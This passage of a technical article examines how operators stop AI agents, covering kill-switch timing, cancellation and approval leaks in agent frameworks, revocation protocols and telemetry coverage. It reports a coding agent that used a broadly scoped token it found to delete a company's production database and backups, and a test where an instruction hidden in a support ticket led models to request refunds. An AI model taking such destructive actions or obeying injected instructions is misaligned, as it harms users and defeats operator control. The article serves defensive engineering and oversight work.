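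Google promised to put every change to its critical programs behind a feature flag that is off by default. It also promised to spread global data gradually, with enough time to notice errors. The gradual spread would give operators more time before a fault reached every region, but it would not make the red button faster.

### Deriving the time limit from the damage

How fast a stop needs to be depends on how fast the agent can do harm. If an agent causes harm at a steady rate r, the total harm H by the time it stops is

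H = r × (detection time + decision time + stop time)

A company can set a time limit for the stop by dividing the amount of harm it is willing to accept by r, the harm done per unit of time, and then subtracting the time it needs to detect the problem and decide to stop.

Suppose the retailer is willing to lose $10,000 in an incident. If every refund is wrong, its workers cost it $80 a second, so it reaches that limit in 125 seconds. If its monitoring takes 60 seconds to raise an alarm and the operator takes 30 to decide, 35 seconds remain for the stop.

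Polling every five seconds meets this limit comfortably. With 60-second polling, the retailer would lose $7,200 before the command and an average of $2,400 after it, which is just within the budget. But if all the workers polled at the same time, the total could reach $12,000. The retailer should therefore compare the 35-second limit with the slowest worker's delay.

The 90 seconds allowed for detection and decision may be too short. *Your AI Feature Needs a Kill Switch That Isn't a Deploy* (tianpan.co) estimates that even a good team rarely gets from detecting a problem to changing the flag in under five minutes. The post gives no data, but if the estimate is right, the retailer loses $24,000 before anyone presses the switch, so even an instant stop would not keep the loss within the budget.

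Detection alone can take longer than that. On 27 February 2026, a faulty configuration change caused errors for customers using Google's Gemini models (Google Cloud, 2026). The errors began at 4:37 a.m. Pacific time, and automated monitoring alerted engineers at 4:54. At the refund workers' rate, those 17 minutes would cost $81,600. Google rolled back the change and restored full service by 6:35. Its status report doesn't include when engineers ordered the rollback, so readers can't tell how much of the remaining 101 minutes was spent on the decision and how much on the stop.

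Software can be much quicker when the violations it checks for are defined in advance. In *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Pathak and Jain (2026) tested their own prototype on five agents that process online orders. They introduced four types of violation, such as sending personal data to the wrong region. Detection took 15.2 seconds with an ordinary dashboard. The prototype took a median of 8.4 milliseconds to detect a violation and 127 milliseconds to act on it.

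Both of the prototype's times start when a logged operation ends, which for a refund could be after the payment. The researchers also had rules for the violations they introduced, but a mistaken refund may not break any such rule. The retailer might discover it only when a clerk compares payments with orders.

If the retailer can't detect such mistakes sooner, it can limit how fast they lose money. For example, the payment service could limit the workers to one refund every two seconds. The possible loss would fall from $80 to $20 a second, so it would take 500 seconds instead of 125 to lose $10,000. After five minutes for detection and decision, 200 seconds would remain for the stop. However, customers would wait longer for their refunds on busy days.

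A promotion often has the opposite effect. If the retailer went from 40 workers to 400, it could lose $800 a second, and would lose the same $10,000 in 12.5 seconds. A switch that was fast enough before the promotion could be far too slow after it.

### Actions that no stop can catch

The calculation assumes that harm builds up over time, but some actions do all their harm at once. Perez, for example, imagines an agent that liquidates an investment portfolio before its owner can react.

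Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The founder, Jeremy Crane, said that a single request had deleted both the database and its volume-level backups, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the company's service was down for 30 hours.

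The agent was working on an unrelated problem when it decided that deleting a database would help, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account from PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account, and used it to send the request. Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately and offered no way to undo it. Railway later recovered the data from its own systems.

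In a copy of his post on Readwise, Crane wrote that he had alerted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes. A faster switch would have made no difference, because a person would still have had to notice the problem, decide to act and send the command within nine seconds, and a single request may leave even less time.

An action like this needs a check before it runs. The agent's software can ask a person for approval, or the company can issue a token that doesn't permit the action. A third option is to delay the action. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could change their minds. After the incident, the company applied the same delay to requests from programs, according to its announcement, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

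A delay gives operators time to stop an irreversible action if it lasts longer than detection, decision and the stop itself take in total. Zhan and colleagues built a version of this comparison into *Airlock*. When planning a stop, the system counts only commands that should arrive before the harmful action could first take effect.

In one test, a smart-home assistant read a faulty schedule and began sending commands to a lamp. In the median case, seven faulty commands had already taken effect when the alert came, and another 13 were still preventable. The first of those 13 was due 7.6 seconds later, which left enough time for a stop even at the busiest site.

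The retailer could apply the same idea by holding every refund for ten minutes before paying it. At two refunds a second, about 1,200 refunds worth $48,000 would be waiting at any moment, and an operator who noticed a problem in time could cancel them all. But the stop has to cancel the waiting refunds as well as halt the workers. If it halts only the workers, refunds already in the queue will keep going out for another ten minutes, and the delay makes the time-to-effect longer.

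## Work that continues after the software reports a stop

When an operator cancels a refund, the software may report that the cancellation succeeded even though the customer still gets the money. Most companies use the cancel command that comes with the agent framework their harness is built on. An agent framework is a library that runs the agent's loop and has its own commands for pausing, cancelling and timing out a run. In *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint from July 2026, Khan tested these commands in six open-source frameworks. In all six, work could still have effects after the framework reported a stop.

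Khan sets four conditions for a real stop, all of which apply at the commit point. "The caller" means the program that started the run.

- While a run waits for a person's approval, no action that needs approval takes effect.
- An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
- When a run resumes, each intended action takes effect at most once.
- Once the caller has seen a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

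The frameworks don't promise these conditions in writing. Khan infers them from command names and documentation, such as a statement that developers can pause "graph execution" in LangGraph, one of the six frameworks. Khan therefore describes the failures as a mismatch with what operators expect and leaves the maintainers to decide which are bugs.

### Testing frameworks without a model

Each of Khan's main tests is a small program, called a probe, that uses ordinary functions in place of the agent. Khan did not use a language model because its choices vary from run to run, and the tests were meant to show what the framework does with a given choice. The probe's tool adds an entry to a log at exactly the point where a real tool would commit its effect. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure, so each probe gives a yes or a no. Every result was the same in at least three computing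 environments.

| Framework and version | Effect after cancellation | Effect after timeout | Parallel effect during approval | Effect repeated on resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes, on a worker thread | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes, on a worker thread | No | Yes | No |
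| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Yes, on a worker thread | Effect lands before the late timeout report | No approval step before actions | No result |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes, even in asynchronous code | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The probes show that a fault exists, but not how often it occurs in practice. Khan works alone and built the repair described below, so independent replication would be valuable.

### Cancellation and timeouts

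Suppose worker 17's refund tool spends two seconds checking an order and then sends the payment. The operator cancels the run after one second, and the framework reports it as cancelled. A second later the tool finishes its check and pays the customer $40.

This can happen in all five Python frameworks if the tool runs on a worker thread. A thread is a sequence of instructions that a program runs alongside others. Frameworks often give a tool its own thread because ordinary code would otherwise hold up the rest of the program while it waits for a reply. Python has no safe way to end a thread from outside, so cancelling the run ends only the task that was waiting for the thread's result. The thread itself continues and sends the payment.

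Asynchronous Python code doesn't need its own thread because it pauses at marked points, usually to wait for a reply, and lets other tasks run. Cancelling an asynchronous tool raises an error where it has paused, and the lines after that point normally don't run. Khan tried asynchronous tools in LangGraph and in Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks, and none had any effect after being cancelled. An asynchronous version of worker 17's tool would stop during the order check.

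In Node, which runs JavaScript on servers, an asynchronous function returns a promise, an object that represents a future result. Node can't interrupt a promise. Its standard cancel command, abort(), only sends a signal that other code may act on. Frontside (2026), which makes a library for managing asynchronous tasks, calls it a request rather than a guarantee. When Khan ran the same asynchronous logic in the Python and Node versions of LangGraph, it stopped cleanly in Python but still produced an effect after the stop in Node.

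A framework can report a stop more accurately if it waits for the current tool calls to finish. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes a framework, which Khan's study did not cover, that lets the caller choose between waiting and cancelling immediately. Waiting lets the current refund go through, but the caller then knows that it did. If the wait exceeds a time limit, the framework cancels immediately and notifies the caller.

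Software can wrongly report a stop if it doesn't wait for the work to end. In one harness that *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* tested, pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced the message "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and took full effect in all three trials.

A timeout adds another risk because the caller may try again. Suppose the retailer allows ten seconds for a refund and the payment service takes 14. At ten seconds the harness receives a timeout error and sends the refund request again. The original refund goes through four seconds later, and unless the payment service detects the duplicate, the customer receives $80.

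The frameworks handle deadlines differently. The tested versions of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no time limit for a whole run, so Khan set one in the surrounding Python code, but effects still occurred after the deadline. CrewAI has a built-in limit, but it reported the timeout only after the tool had finished and its effect had occurred, so the caller also waited past the deadline. OpenAI's framework rejected timeouts on synchronous tools, which is inconvenient for developers but lets them discover the problem while writing the program rather than during an incident.

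### A parallel action while approval is pending

Many frameworks let a model request several actions in one turn and then run those actions in parallel. Suppose a refund worker requests a refund, which needs a clerk's approval, and an e-mail telling the customer that the money is on its way. The refund branch pauses for approval, but the e-mail branch keeps going and sends the message. The framework waits for the e-mail branch to finish before it returns control to the program that asks the clerk for approval. If the clerk rejects the refund, the customer will already have an e-mail saying it is coming.

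Khan calls this a sibling leak and found it in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. CrewAI, by contrast, asks for human feedback only after the tool has run. A clerk can't prevent the leak by answering faster, because the leaked action takes effect before the approval question appears. In a demonstration, a real web request arrived 512 milliseconds before the test program's rejection.

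To check that the hand-written probes weren't unusual, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph. Each had three to eight nodes (the functions that make up a workflow) and one approval point. The results depended entirely on where an effect stood in relation to the approval:

- Of the effects running in parallel with the approval in the same step, 577 of 577 landed during the pause.
- Of the parallel effects scheduled for a later step, none of 331 did.
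- Of the effects that came after the approval on the same branch, none of 363 did.

Khan claims only that an action which needs approval should wait for it, and agrees that unrelated branches should keep running. The e-mail never needed approval, which could justify sending it, but it isn't unrelated, since it is true only if the refund goes ahead. In LangGraph, the retailer can avoid the problem by placing the e-mail after the approval on the same branch. But a developer has to know about the leak to do this, and a model that chooses its own tool calls may still request the refund and the e-mail at once.

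### Actions repeated on resume

LangGraph resumes a paused run by restarting the interrupted node from the beginning. Suppose one node sends a $40 refund and then asks a clerk to approve a gift voucher. When the clerk answers, the node restarts and sends a second $40 refund before continuing past the approval request. Khan found the same behaviour in the JavaScript version. Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks avoid this by saving the results of completed work and reusing them.

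LangGraph's documentation warns developers about this. LangChain's *durable execution* advises them to wrap every action with a side effect in a "task", so that a resumed run retrieves the saved result instead of repeating the action. In a forum post, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer complains that their team has to split nodes in two to keep work from running twice, and that they see duplicate log lines after every resume. When telemetry is compared with a ledger, two log lines could therefore mean two refunds or one refund logged twice.

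LlamaIndex keeps completed steps but, according to its *durable workflows*, reruns an interrupted step from the beginning, so that step's side effects must be safe to repeat.

In *Resume Means Resume*, an August follow-up, Khan (2026) examined how five frameworks continue after an interruption. When Khan killed a LangGraph process and restarted it, the framework repeated work it had already recorded as done. CrewAI also repeated completed actions, contrary to its documentation. If an operator stops a refund worker by killing its process, restarting it could therefore cause duplicate refunds.

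The follow-up also found that one approval can trigger the same action several times. When several processes tried to resume the same paused run at once, nearly all of them carried out the approved action. With two processes on separate machines, the action happened twice in all ten trials. If two of the retailer's servers resume the same run after a clerk approves a refund, the customer may get two refunds.

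### How often models cause a leak

A sibling leak can happen only when a model requests actions in parallel. Khan wrote ten tasks, ran each 100 times per model, and counted how often the model requested a sensitive action and a harmless lookup in the same turn. GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4% of the runs in which it called the sensitive tool. DeepSeek V4-flash never did. The rates varied greatly by task, and on one cleanup task GPT-4o made both requests in the same turn in 75 of 100 runs.

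Khan then connected four live models to an unmodified LangGraph and ran three of the tasks that had produced parallel requests. An effect occurred during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. With 300 runs per model, this happened 133 times with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and never with DeepSeek's model. It happened every time a model made the parallel request.

The design of the test workflow contributed to that result. Khan put the approval pause on one branch and the sensitive action on another, so the action never had to wait. If the retailer puts each refund directly behind its own approval, the refund will wait, though a lookup may run in the meantime. The 215 runs show that live models can trigger the fault in a workflow laid out like Khan's, but not how often agents in ordinary use do so.

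The models were more orderly on tasks that Khan didn't write. In τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline, GPT-4o and Claude mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. Neither model requested a lookup alongside a sensitive action in the 71 turns that included one. Claude never requested two or more changes together, but GPT-4o did in 9 of its 52 turns with a sensitive action.

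The task can make parallel requests much more likely. Khan gave GPT-4o jobs made up of two independent actions, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, and it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Refunding a customer and then e-mailing them could well lead to parallel requests too. An attacker can also cause them. When Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7.

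Khan also searched public bug reports and found 13 incidents of the same kinds. Six involved repeated work, five involved approvals in parallel branches and two involved cancellation. None of the reports described an action taking effect while someone was still deciding on it. Khan suggests that operators may not notice when this happens, or may blame the tool. The retailer could check its own records for this by comparing the time of each approval with the times of that run's other effects.

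### Running the agent on a workflow engine

Engineers may suggest replacing the framework's pause and resume commands with a durable-execution engine, which records each completed step so that a program can continue after a crash. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a widely used engine of this kind, with automatic retries turned off so that they couldn't affect the results.

Temporal solved the problem of repeated actions. Khan shut down the program during an approval pause and had a new copy rebuild the run from its history. Temporal reused the recorded result of the completed action, so the action took effect only once.

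It did not solve the other problems. A parallel action still took effect while the run was waiting for approval, and an action that overran its deadline still committed after the timeout. Khan doesn't count the parallel action as a broken expectation, because Temporal's documentation doesn't suggest that a waiting branch blocks the others.

A running action sends Temporal short messages, called heartbeats, to show that it is still working. Heartbeats are also the only documented way for the action to receive a cancellation. A blocking action that sent no heartbeats committed its effect after Temporal had reported to the caller that the run had ended, but the same action with heartbeats received the cancellation and committed nothing. The interval between heartbeats therefore adds to the time-to-effect, as a polling interval does.

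Khan recommends this kind of engine for new systems. Moving an existing agent onto one means rewriting the code that controls the order of its work, and the team would still need a way to hold back parallel actions.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan argues that while an approval is pending, a framework that runs branches in parallel can only make the other branches wait, let their effects through, or have something outside the step's own schedule check each effect. None of the tested frameworks makes the other branches wait, which would slow execution.

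Khan's repair, SoundGate, does the checking in a separate program. A short wrapper around each tool (22 lines in Python) asks the gate for permission before committing an effect. The request names the run and gives a key that identifies the action, such as "refund for order 5512". The gate then goes through these rules in order:

1. If an operator has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action, it refuses the repeat.
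3. If someone has rejected this action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until someone decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action.

With the gate in place, worker 17's thread would still finish checking the order after the cancellation, but the gate would block the payment. The framework would still have its scheduling faults, but they would no longer cause effects such as this payment.

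If the retailer uses only the order number as the key, a customer owed two partial refunds on one order will receive just one. If the harness generates a new key for each attempt, the gate can't detect a repeat and the customer may receive the same refund twice.

When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with the gate, no effect leaked. The gate also blocked the faults that the probes had found in all six frameworks. To test whether the gate would interfere with legitimate work, Khan ran 20 τ-bench conversations with every change approved immediately. All 20 changes went through, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds. Eight conversations ended differently than they did without the gate, some better and some worse, which Khan attributes to randomness in the models. Twenty conversations are too few to rule out a small effect on the success rate.

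The gate adds little delay. A request takes a median of 53 microseconds when the gate keeps its records only in memory. Writing each decision to disk before replying, so that a crash can't erase it, raises the median to between 7 and 11 milliseconds. In that mode the gate handled about 12,000 requests a second from 128 simultaneous clients, far more than the retailer's two refunds a second. If the gate is down, the wrapper blocks all refunds.

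These results hold only if every effect passes through the gate. If a developer forgets to wrap one tool, its effects go out unchecked and nobody sees an error. Finding all the tools in an existing program is probably a bigger burden than the delay.

Khan's stronger safeguard, like the internal network in *aiAuthZ*, lets the tool's process make network connections only to the gate. A tool that someone forgot to wrap then fails with an error the first time it tries to connect to an outside service. But a wrapped refund tool couldn't reach the payment service either, so the retailer would need another program to send the payments that the gate releases. Effects that don't use the network, such as writing to a shared file, need separate restrictions.

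A gate also has to receive the stop command. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) tested agents whose calls passed through several gates. When the gates received an order withdrawing an agent's authority, they refused all 31 later calls. In 20 runs where the order was recorded but didn't reach all the gates, the agents made 344 more calls and committed 145 effects.

Even a gate that has received the stop can't recall an action it has already released. If it releases a refund just before the operator cancels, the payment may still go through. A fence can prevent this by checking at the sink and refusing any effect from stopped work, even if the request was sent before the stop. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* reports tests in which late effects went through when the system only cancelled the work, but a fence rejected them. For refunds, the payment service would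 have to provide the fence, and a task that uses several providers would need one at each.

### Fixes since July

Some repairs were under way before Khan published. In January 2026, LangGraph's maintainers closed three bugs involving parallel approvals and accepted a partial fix for resuming after a single approval. Their own request for a general solution was still open in July. Khan also reported that LangGraph can save its records in the wrong order, so that after a crash the same workflow repeats an action on one computer but not on another. Other developers reproduced the problem, and three proposed fixes were awaiting a decision.

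The August follow-up found that LangGraph 1.2.9 no longer had two faults users had reported in earlier versions. Another fault was present in every version Khan tested, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9. If someone goes back to an earlier approval point and gives a different answer, LangGraph stores the new answer but never uses it. For example, if a clerk returned to an approved refund and rejected it to see what would have happened, the clerk would get the approved result again.

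Zhan and colleagues list the stop controls in a later release of CrewAI, 1.15.28. This release lets a developer insert a check before each tool call, and the check could block a refund. But the call goes ahead if the check crashes with most kinds of error. CrewAI still has no command for cancelling a run, and its built-in human review still happens after the action.

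## Showing that delegated and queued work has ended too

A refund can leave the agent's own software before anyone stops it. Worker 17 might hand part of its job to another company's agent, or put a message in a queue for a different program to read an hour later. Even a perfect cancel command in the agent's framework can't end that work, because the other agent or program can finish it without worker 17.

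*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang, September 2026) uses the word "carrier" for anything that can keep, pass on or use an agent's authority. The table applies this idea to the retailer.

| Carrier | How it could outlast worker 17 | What would show that it has ended |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated credential | A script holds a second key made from the worker's key | The issuer refuses both keys |
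| Sub-agent | Another company's agent is preparing a refund | A final status for the task and for everything it delegated |
| Queue entry | A message asks another program to pay a customer | A record that a program refused or finished it |
| Timer | A scheduled job pays outstanding refunds at midnight | The schedule is off and no run is under way |
| Webhook (a web address that outside systems call to report an event) | A courier's "parcel returned" notice triggers a refund | The program behind the address refuses to act on the notice |
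| Reservation | The payment service is holding $40 for a customer | The service releases the money or refuses to pay it out |

### What a cancellation promises in MCP and A2A

Agents can hand work to other systems through two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different companies delegate tasks to each other. Both have a cancel command, but sending it does not guarantee that the work will stop.

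In the Model Context Protocol, the agent's side is the client and the tool's side is the server. Under the rules in the protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a server that receives a cancellation should stop the request and send no response. It may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it. The client should ignore any response that arrives late. So if a refund goes through after the cancellation, the server may never report it, and a worker that follows the rules will discard any report that does come. Either way, the worker's log will show the refund as cancelled even though the customer received it.

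For longer jobs, a server can return a task whose status the client checks periodically. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task with an empty response, but is "not obligated to actually stop the work". The status may remain "working" afterwards, and the task may still end as "completed". An earlier version, Model Context Protocol (2025), described cancellation as returning the task's final state.

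A client may delete its records of a task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. A team timing a stop should keep those records and continue checking the task until it reaches a final status.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes cancellation as an attempt whose success "is not guaranteed". The server returns the task with its updated status, or an error if it can't cancel the task. Zhan and colleagues point out that A2A has no command that cancels everything. An operator has to list the tasks, at most 100 per request, and cancel them one by one. If the refund workers had 300 tasks with an outside agent, the operator would need at least three list requests and 300 cancellations. The operator should stop the workers first, or they may create new tasks while the old ones are being cancelled.

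A2A also lets agents work together without seeing each other's internal state or tools, so the retailer may not know what an outside agent has delegated further. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for the A2A cancel command, says only that developers should expect no more updates on a cancelled task if the agent supports cancellation, so the agent could keep working after its updates stop.

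Zhu and Wang defend these weak promises because a remote provider may be unable to stop the work by the time a cancellation arrives, and no protocol could guarantee otherwise. Cancellation can work well when the receiving program cooperates. *Nexus* (2026) tested a job of twelve stages, each of which waited 200 milliseconds and then wrote a record. Twelve runs checked for a cancellation before each write, and twelve did not. After a cancellation at stage three, every run with the check stopped there, while the runs without it wrote all twelve records. But the check can't interrupt arbitrary code, or a request that a model provider is already processing.

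### A queued message that outlasts the stop

Zhu and Wang show with a counterexample why an operator can't infer a complete stop from several successful partial ones. In the retailer's terms, worker 17 asks the payment service to reserve $40 and puts a message in a queue, asking a payout agent to turn the reservation into a payment. The operator then stops worker 17 and makes three checks:

- The cancel command returned success.
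- The token that worker 17 used is no longer valid.
- Worker 17's process has exited.

All three observations are correct. But the queue had already accepted the message, so the payout agent reads it, completes the reservation and pays the customer without needing worker 17's token.

The operator could shut down the payout agent too. But if that agent also pays compensation for the complaints team, under a separate permission, shutting it down would stop those payments as well. If the operator leaves it running, it might use the complaints team's permission to carry out worker 17's refund. A correct stop has to block the refund and let the compensation through.

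### Closing every path in order

The paper's protocol starts from a root, the original permission from which a set of agents derives its authority. The refund workers' root might be a standing permission from the finance director. The protocol numbers each version of a root, and a stop retires one version. If the current version is 7, the stop proceeds as follows.

1. **Retire the authority.** A central ledger marks version 7 as retired. In the same transaction, it fixes the list of systems through which version 7 could cause an effect, and the list of messages between them that are already on record under version 7.
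2. **Stop new grants.** The issuer now refuses to create, delegate, reactivate or widen any authority under version 7. A program that already holds such authority can still use it.
3. **Fence each sink.** The payment service and every other sink start refusing effects that rely on version 7. For each such effect that a sink accepted before its fence, it issues a receipt once the fence is in place.
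4. **Account for every message between services.** Each message has its own identifier and needs exactly one recorded outcome. Either a listed system accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under a deadline that the system enforces.
5. **Combine the evidence.** Each system signs a statement about its fence, its remaining work and its messages. A verifier checks that the statements concern the same stop and cover the whole list, and only then issues a certificate.

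One service's report can't show that no work remains. Suppose the retailer's queue reports that it has nothing to send, then a delayed message enters it and leaves for the payout agent. Just before the message arrives, the payout agent reports an empty inbox. Both reports are true, but a refund is on its way. Matching message identifiers catches errors that totals would hide, such as a lost message offset by a duplicate.

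The order of entries in each sink's own log determines whether an effect came before or after that sink's fence, so the protocol never has to compare clocks at different companies.

The fences also set an upper bound on the time-to-effect. Suppose the payment service has its fence in place 3 seconds after the stop command and the voucher supplier takes 40 seconds. If those are the only sinks, nothing under version 7 can commit after 40 seconds, however many messages are still waiting. A refund accepted at second 2 may take days to reach the customer, but it committed before the fence was in place.

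### Three verdicts

The paper's verifier returns one of three verdicts: quiescent (the work has ended), not quiescent (it has not ended), or indeterminate (the evidence is insufficient to decide).

The verifier first checks for proof that something is still live, such as an unfinished task, a message without an outcome or an effect that a sink accepted after its fence. One such finding makes the verdict "not ended", even if other evidence is missing. Without such a finding, the verdict is "indeterminate" if a system hasn't responded, a system's fence is unconfirmed or two statements conflict. The verdict is "ended" only when the evidence is complete and consistent.

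Suppose the voucher supplier doesn't answer for ten minutes. Its system might have crashed before issuing any vouchers, or it might be issuing them while its connection to the retailer is down. The retailer gets no reply in either case, so it can't find out which is true by waiting longer. The protocol therefore never gives an "ended" verdict on the basis of a timeout or repeated failed attempts to reach a service.

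If the payment service itself enforces an expiry by refusing a reservation after 15 minutes, then the fact that 15 minutes have passed can be evidence that the reservation is no longer usable. Zhu and Wang accept this evidence only if the service has a trustworthy clock and the protocol allows for known clock errors and delays.

With a rule this strict, the retailer may never get a certificate if one provider never answers, even if everything else has stopped. The operator can isolate that provider or escalate the problem, but must not record the stop as complete. That seems right for a readiness check, where wrongly recording work as ended would do more harm than delaying a promotion.

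### Keeping a shared worker running

For each piece of work, the protocol records which permissions would allow it and which one it is currently using. Suppose either the refund permission or the complaints team's permission would allow a $40 compensation payment, and the payment is using the refund permission. When the retailer retires that permission, the payment may continue only after an explicit switch to the complaints team's permission.

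The switch to the complaints team's permission happens in a single step. The system checks that this permission is current and sufficient by itself, then makes a new authorisation decision. The payment must stay the same, so nobody can use the switch to change the amount or the recipient. The system then issues a single-use receipt. If the payment had needed both permissions, losing one would end it.

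The complaints team never approved worker 17's refund, so the refund has no such alternative. The payout agent can therefore keep paying compensation while the payment service rejects the refund.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, work out which agents should lose their authority when someone withdraws a single delegation. They draw agents as points and delegations as arrows, starting from trusted roots. If G is the whole graph, e is the withdrawn arrow and reach(G) is the set of agents that a root can reach by following arrows, the agents that lose authority are

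T = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The backslash means "without". T contains every agent that some root could reach before the withdrawal but no root can reach afterwards. If the refund desk and the complaints team both delegate to the payout agent, withdrawing the refund desk's delegation leaves T empty, because the payout agent can still be reached through the complaints team.

Simpler rules revoke either too much or too little. One common rule revokes the agent at the end of the arrow and everything below it. In 320 test cases where an agent had a second source of authority, that rule revoked the agent every time, while VERA preserved it every time. Another rule follows the arrows only within the company's own systems. In all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have reached another company, that rule left agents with authority they should have lost.

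When several delegations are withdrawn at once, software can fail to revoke an agent's authority, which matters in an emergency. If the retailer withdraws the refund desk's and the complaints team's delegations together, the payout agent should lose its authority. A program that considers each withdrawal separately will find a remaining route to the agent both times and revoke nothing. In randomly generated graphs, considering withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of the combinations tested. An operator's software should therefore remove all the withdrawn delegations from the graph before it calculates which agents still have authority.

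The 320 and 880 cases come from workflows the researchers ran in LangGraph under controlled conditions, so they don't show how often companies have these problems. The formula also assumes that any one route is sufficient, and Liu and colleagues don't specify how a revocation reaches the affected agents. VERA identifies the agents that should lose authority. Zhu and Wang's protocol also handles the messages those agents had already sent and the reservations they had made.

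### Seventeen tests without a real provider

Zhu and Wang wrote a working version of their protocol and ran 17 test cases, each with a registered expected result. The tests that compare different stops use a separate worker process with an effect already scheduled. The controller cancels the work, and the worker acknowledges the cancellation but then presents the same effect to the sink anyway. These tests differ in whether the controller also retires the authority and fences the sink.

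| What the controller did | Cases | Late effect at the sink |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the work | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancelled it and retired the authority, without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled it, retired the authority and fenced the sink | 2 | Refused in both |
| Restarted the ledger after fencing the sink | 1 | Refused |
| Fenced the sink while another process held an outdated copy of the ledger | 1 | Refused |

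The second row shows why the protocol needs its third step. Retiring the authority prevented new grants, but the scheduled effect still went through because the sink had no fence. The scheduled effect was the same in the first three rows, so the fence accounts for the refusals.

The other ten cases test the record-keeping. Two cases with missing evidence stayed indeterminate, and two with known unfinished work were classified as not ended. In another case, a job continued under its second permission after the required switch. One case accounted for two effects that the sink had accepted before its fence, and the remaining four covered invalid requests, such as an attempt to reopen a closed message channel.

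All 17 cases matched their registered outcomes. A separately written checker produced the same results for all 17 and rejected all 44 altered records, even though Zhu and Wang had recalculated the checksums to hide the alterations.

The tests wrote harmless entries to a local ledger and involved no real provider, payments or network requests. They support the claims that the software follows its design and that a late effect can still occur when work is only cancelled. They don't show that a real payment service could install such a fence, and without one the verdict could not be "ended".

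### What the proof leaves out

Zhu and Wang also prove that, under their assumptions, the verifier never issues a false certificate. The proof concerns future effects under the retired permission. Refunds that the payment service accepted before its fence remain paid, and the certificate ensures only that each has a receipt. Recovering the money is a separate task that needs its own authority, and the retailer shouldn't give that task to the workers it has just stopped.

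If a service offers no reliable way to query its work, fence it, let it expire or confirm its outcome, the retailer can't show that the work has ended. The retailer can find this out before a promotion by asking each provider what evidence it supplies. If the voucher supplier can provide none, the retailer might keep vouchers away from its agents, or route voucher requests through a service that can refuse them.

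An unlisted path is more dangerous than a service that doesn't respond. If the retailer forgets that its workers can also submit refunds as a batch file, the verifier won't check that path or detect that anything is missing. It could then issue a certificate while the batch is still sending refunds. The proof is valid only if the list is complete, which the retailer has to establish by other means.

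## Whether the records show everything the agent does

The retailer can check whether its list of paths is complete by comparing its telemetry with the payment service's ledger, which contains every refund the service has paid, no matter who requested it. If a worker's refund is in the ledger but missing from the telemetry, somebody has overlooked a path or failed to log it.

The comparison gives two ratios, one for effects and one for paths:

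effect coverage = effects found in both telemetry and the independent record ÷ all effects in the independent record

path coverage = paths whose effects appear in telemetry ÷ all paths to the sink

An independent record is one that the sink or the network keeps, such as this ledger.

### Sixty missing refunds

Suppose the ledger shows 10,000 refunds from the workers over 83 minutes, and telemetry contains 9,940 of them. Effect coverage is 99.4%, so the retailer might dismiss the 60 missing refunds as noise, even though they all took the same path. They were sent by a small background program that waits and resends a refund when the payment service doesn't respond, and its developer never added logging. The workers have 12 paths to the payment service, so path coverage is 11 out of 12, or about 92%.

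Effect coverage depends on how much traffic each path carries. If path p carries a share sₚ of all effects, and telemetry records a fraction cₚ of them, then

effect coverage = Σₚ sₚ × cₚ

The retry program, which is not logged, handles 0.6% of refunds on an ordinary day. If the payment service has problems for an hour and one refund in five needs a retry, effect coverage for that hour falls to 80%, even though the logging hasn't changed. An operator is also more likely to press the switch during such an hour, and most of the refunds that continue after the stop would then come from the retry program.

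Suppose also that 240 of the 9,940 entries name the fleet but not the worker. The retailer can then trace 9,700 refunds, or 97%, to an agent and a run. It needs the run as well as the agent because worker 17 issues about 180 refunds an hour, and only one customer's request may have gone wrong.

New entries also take time to become searchable. If the delay is 90 seconds, the latest 180 refunds, worth $7,200, are always missing from the operator's search results. A team should measure the longest delay it sees and wait at least that long after a stop before counting refunds. If its alarms rely on the same search, the delay also adds to detection time.

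### Sending a marked refund down every path

The retailer can measure coverage as follows.

1. For each sink, list the credentials it accepts and every program that holds one. Include retries, batch files, scheduled jobs, queues and outside agents.
2. Choose an independent record for each sink, such as the payment ledger, the database's own change log or the mail provider's delivery list.
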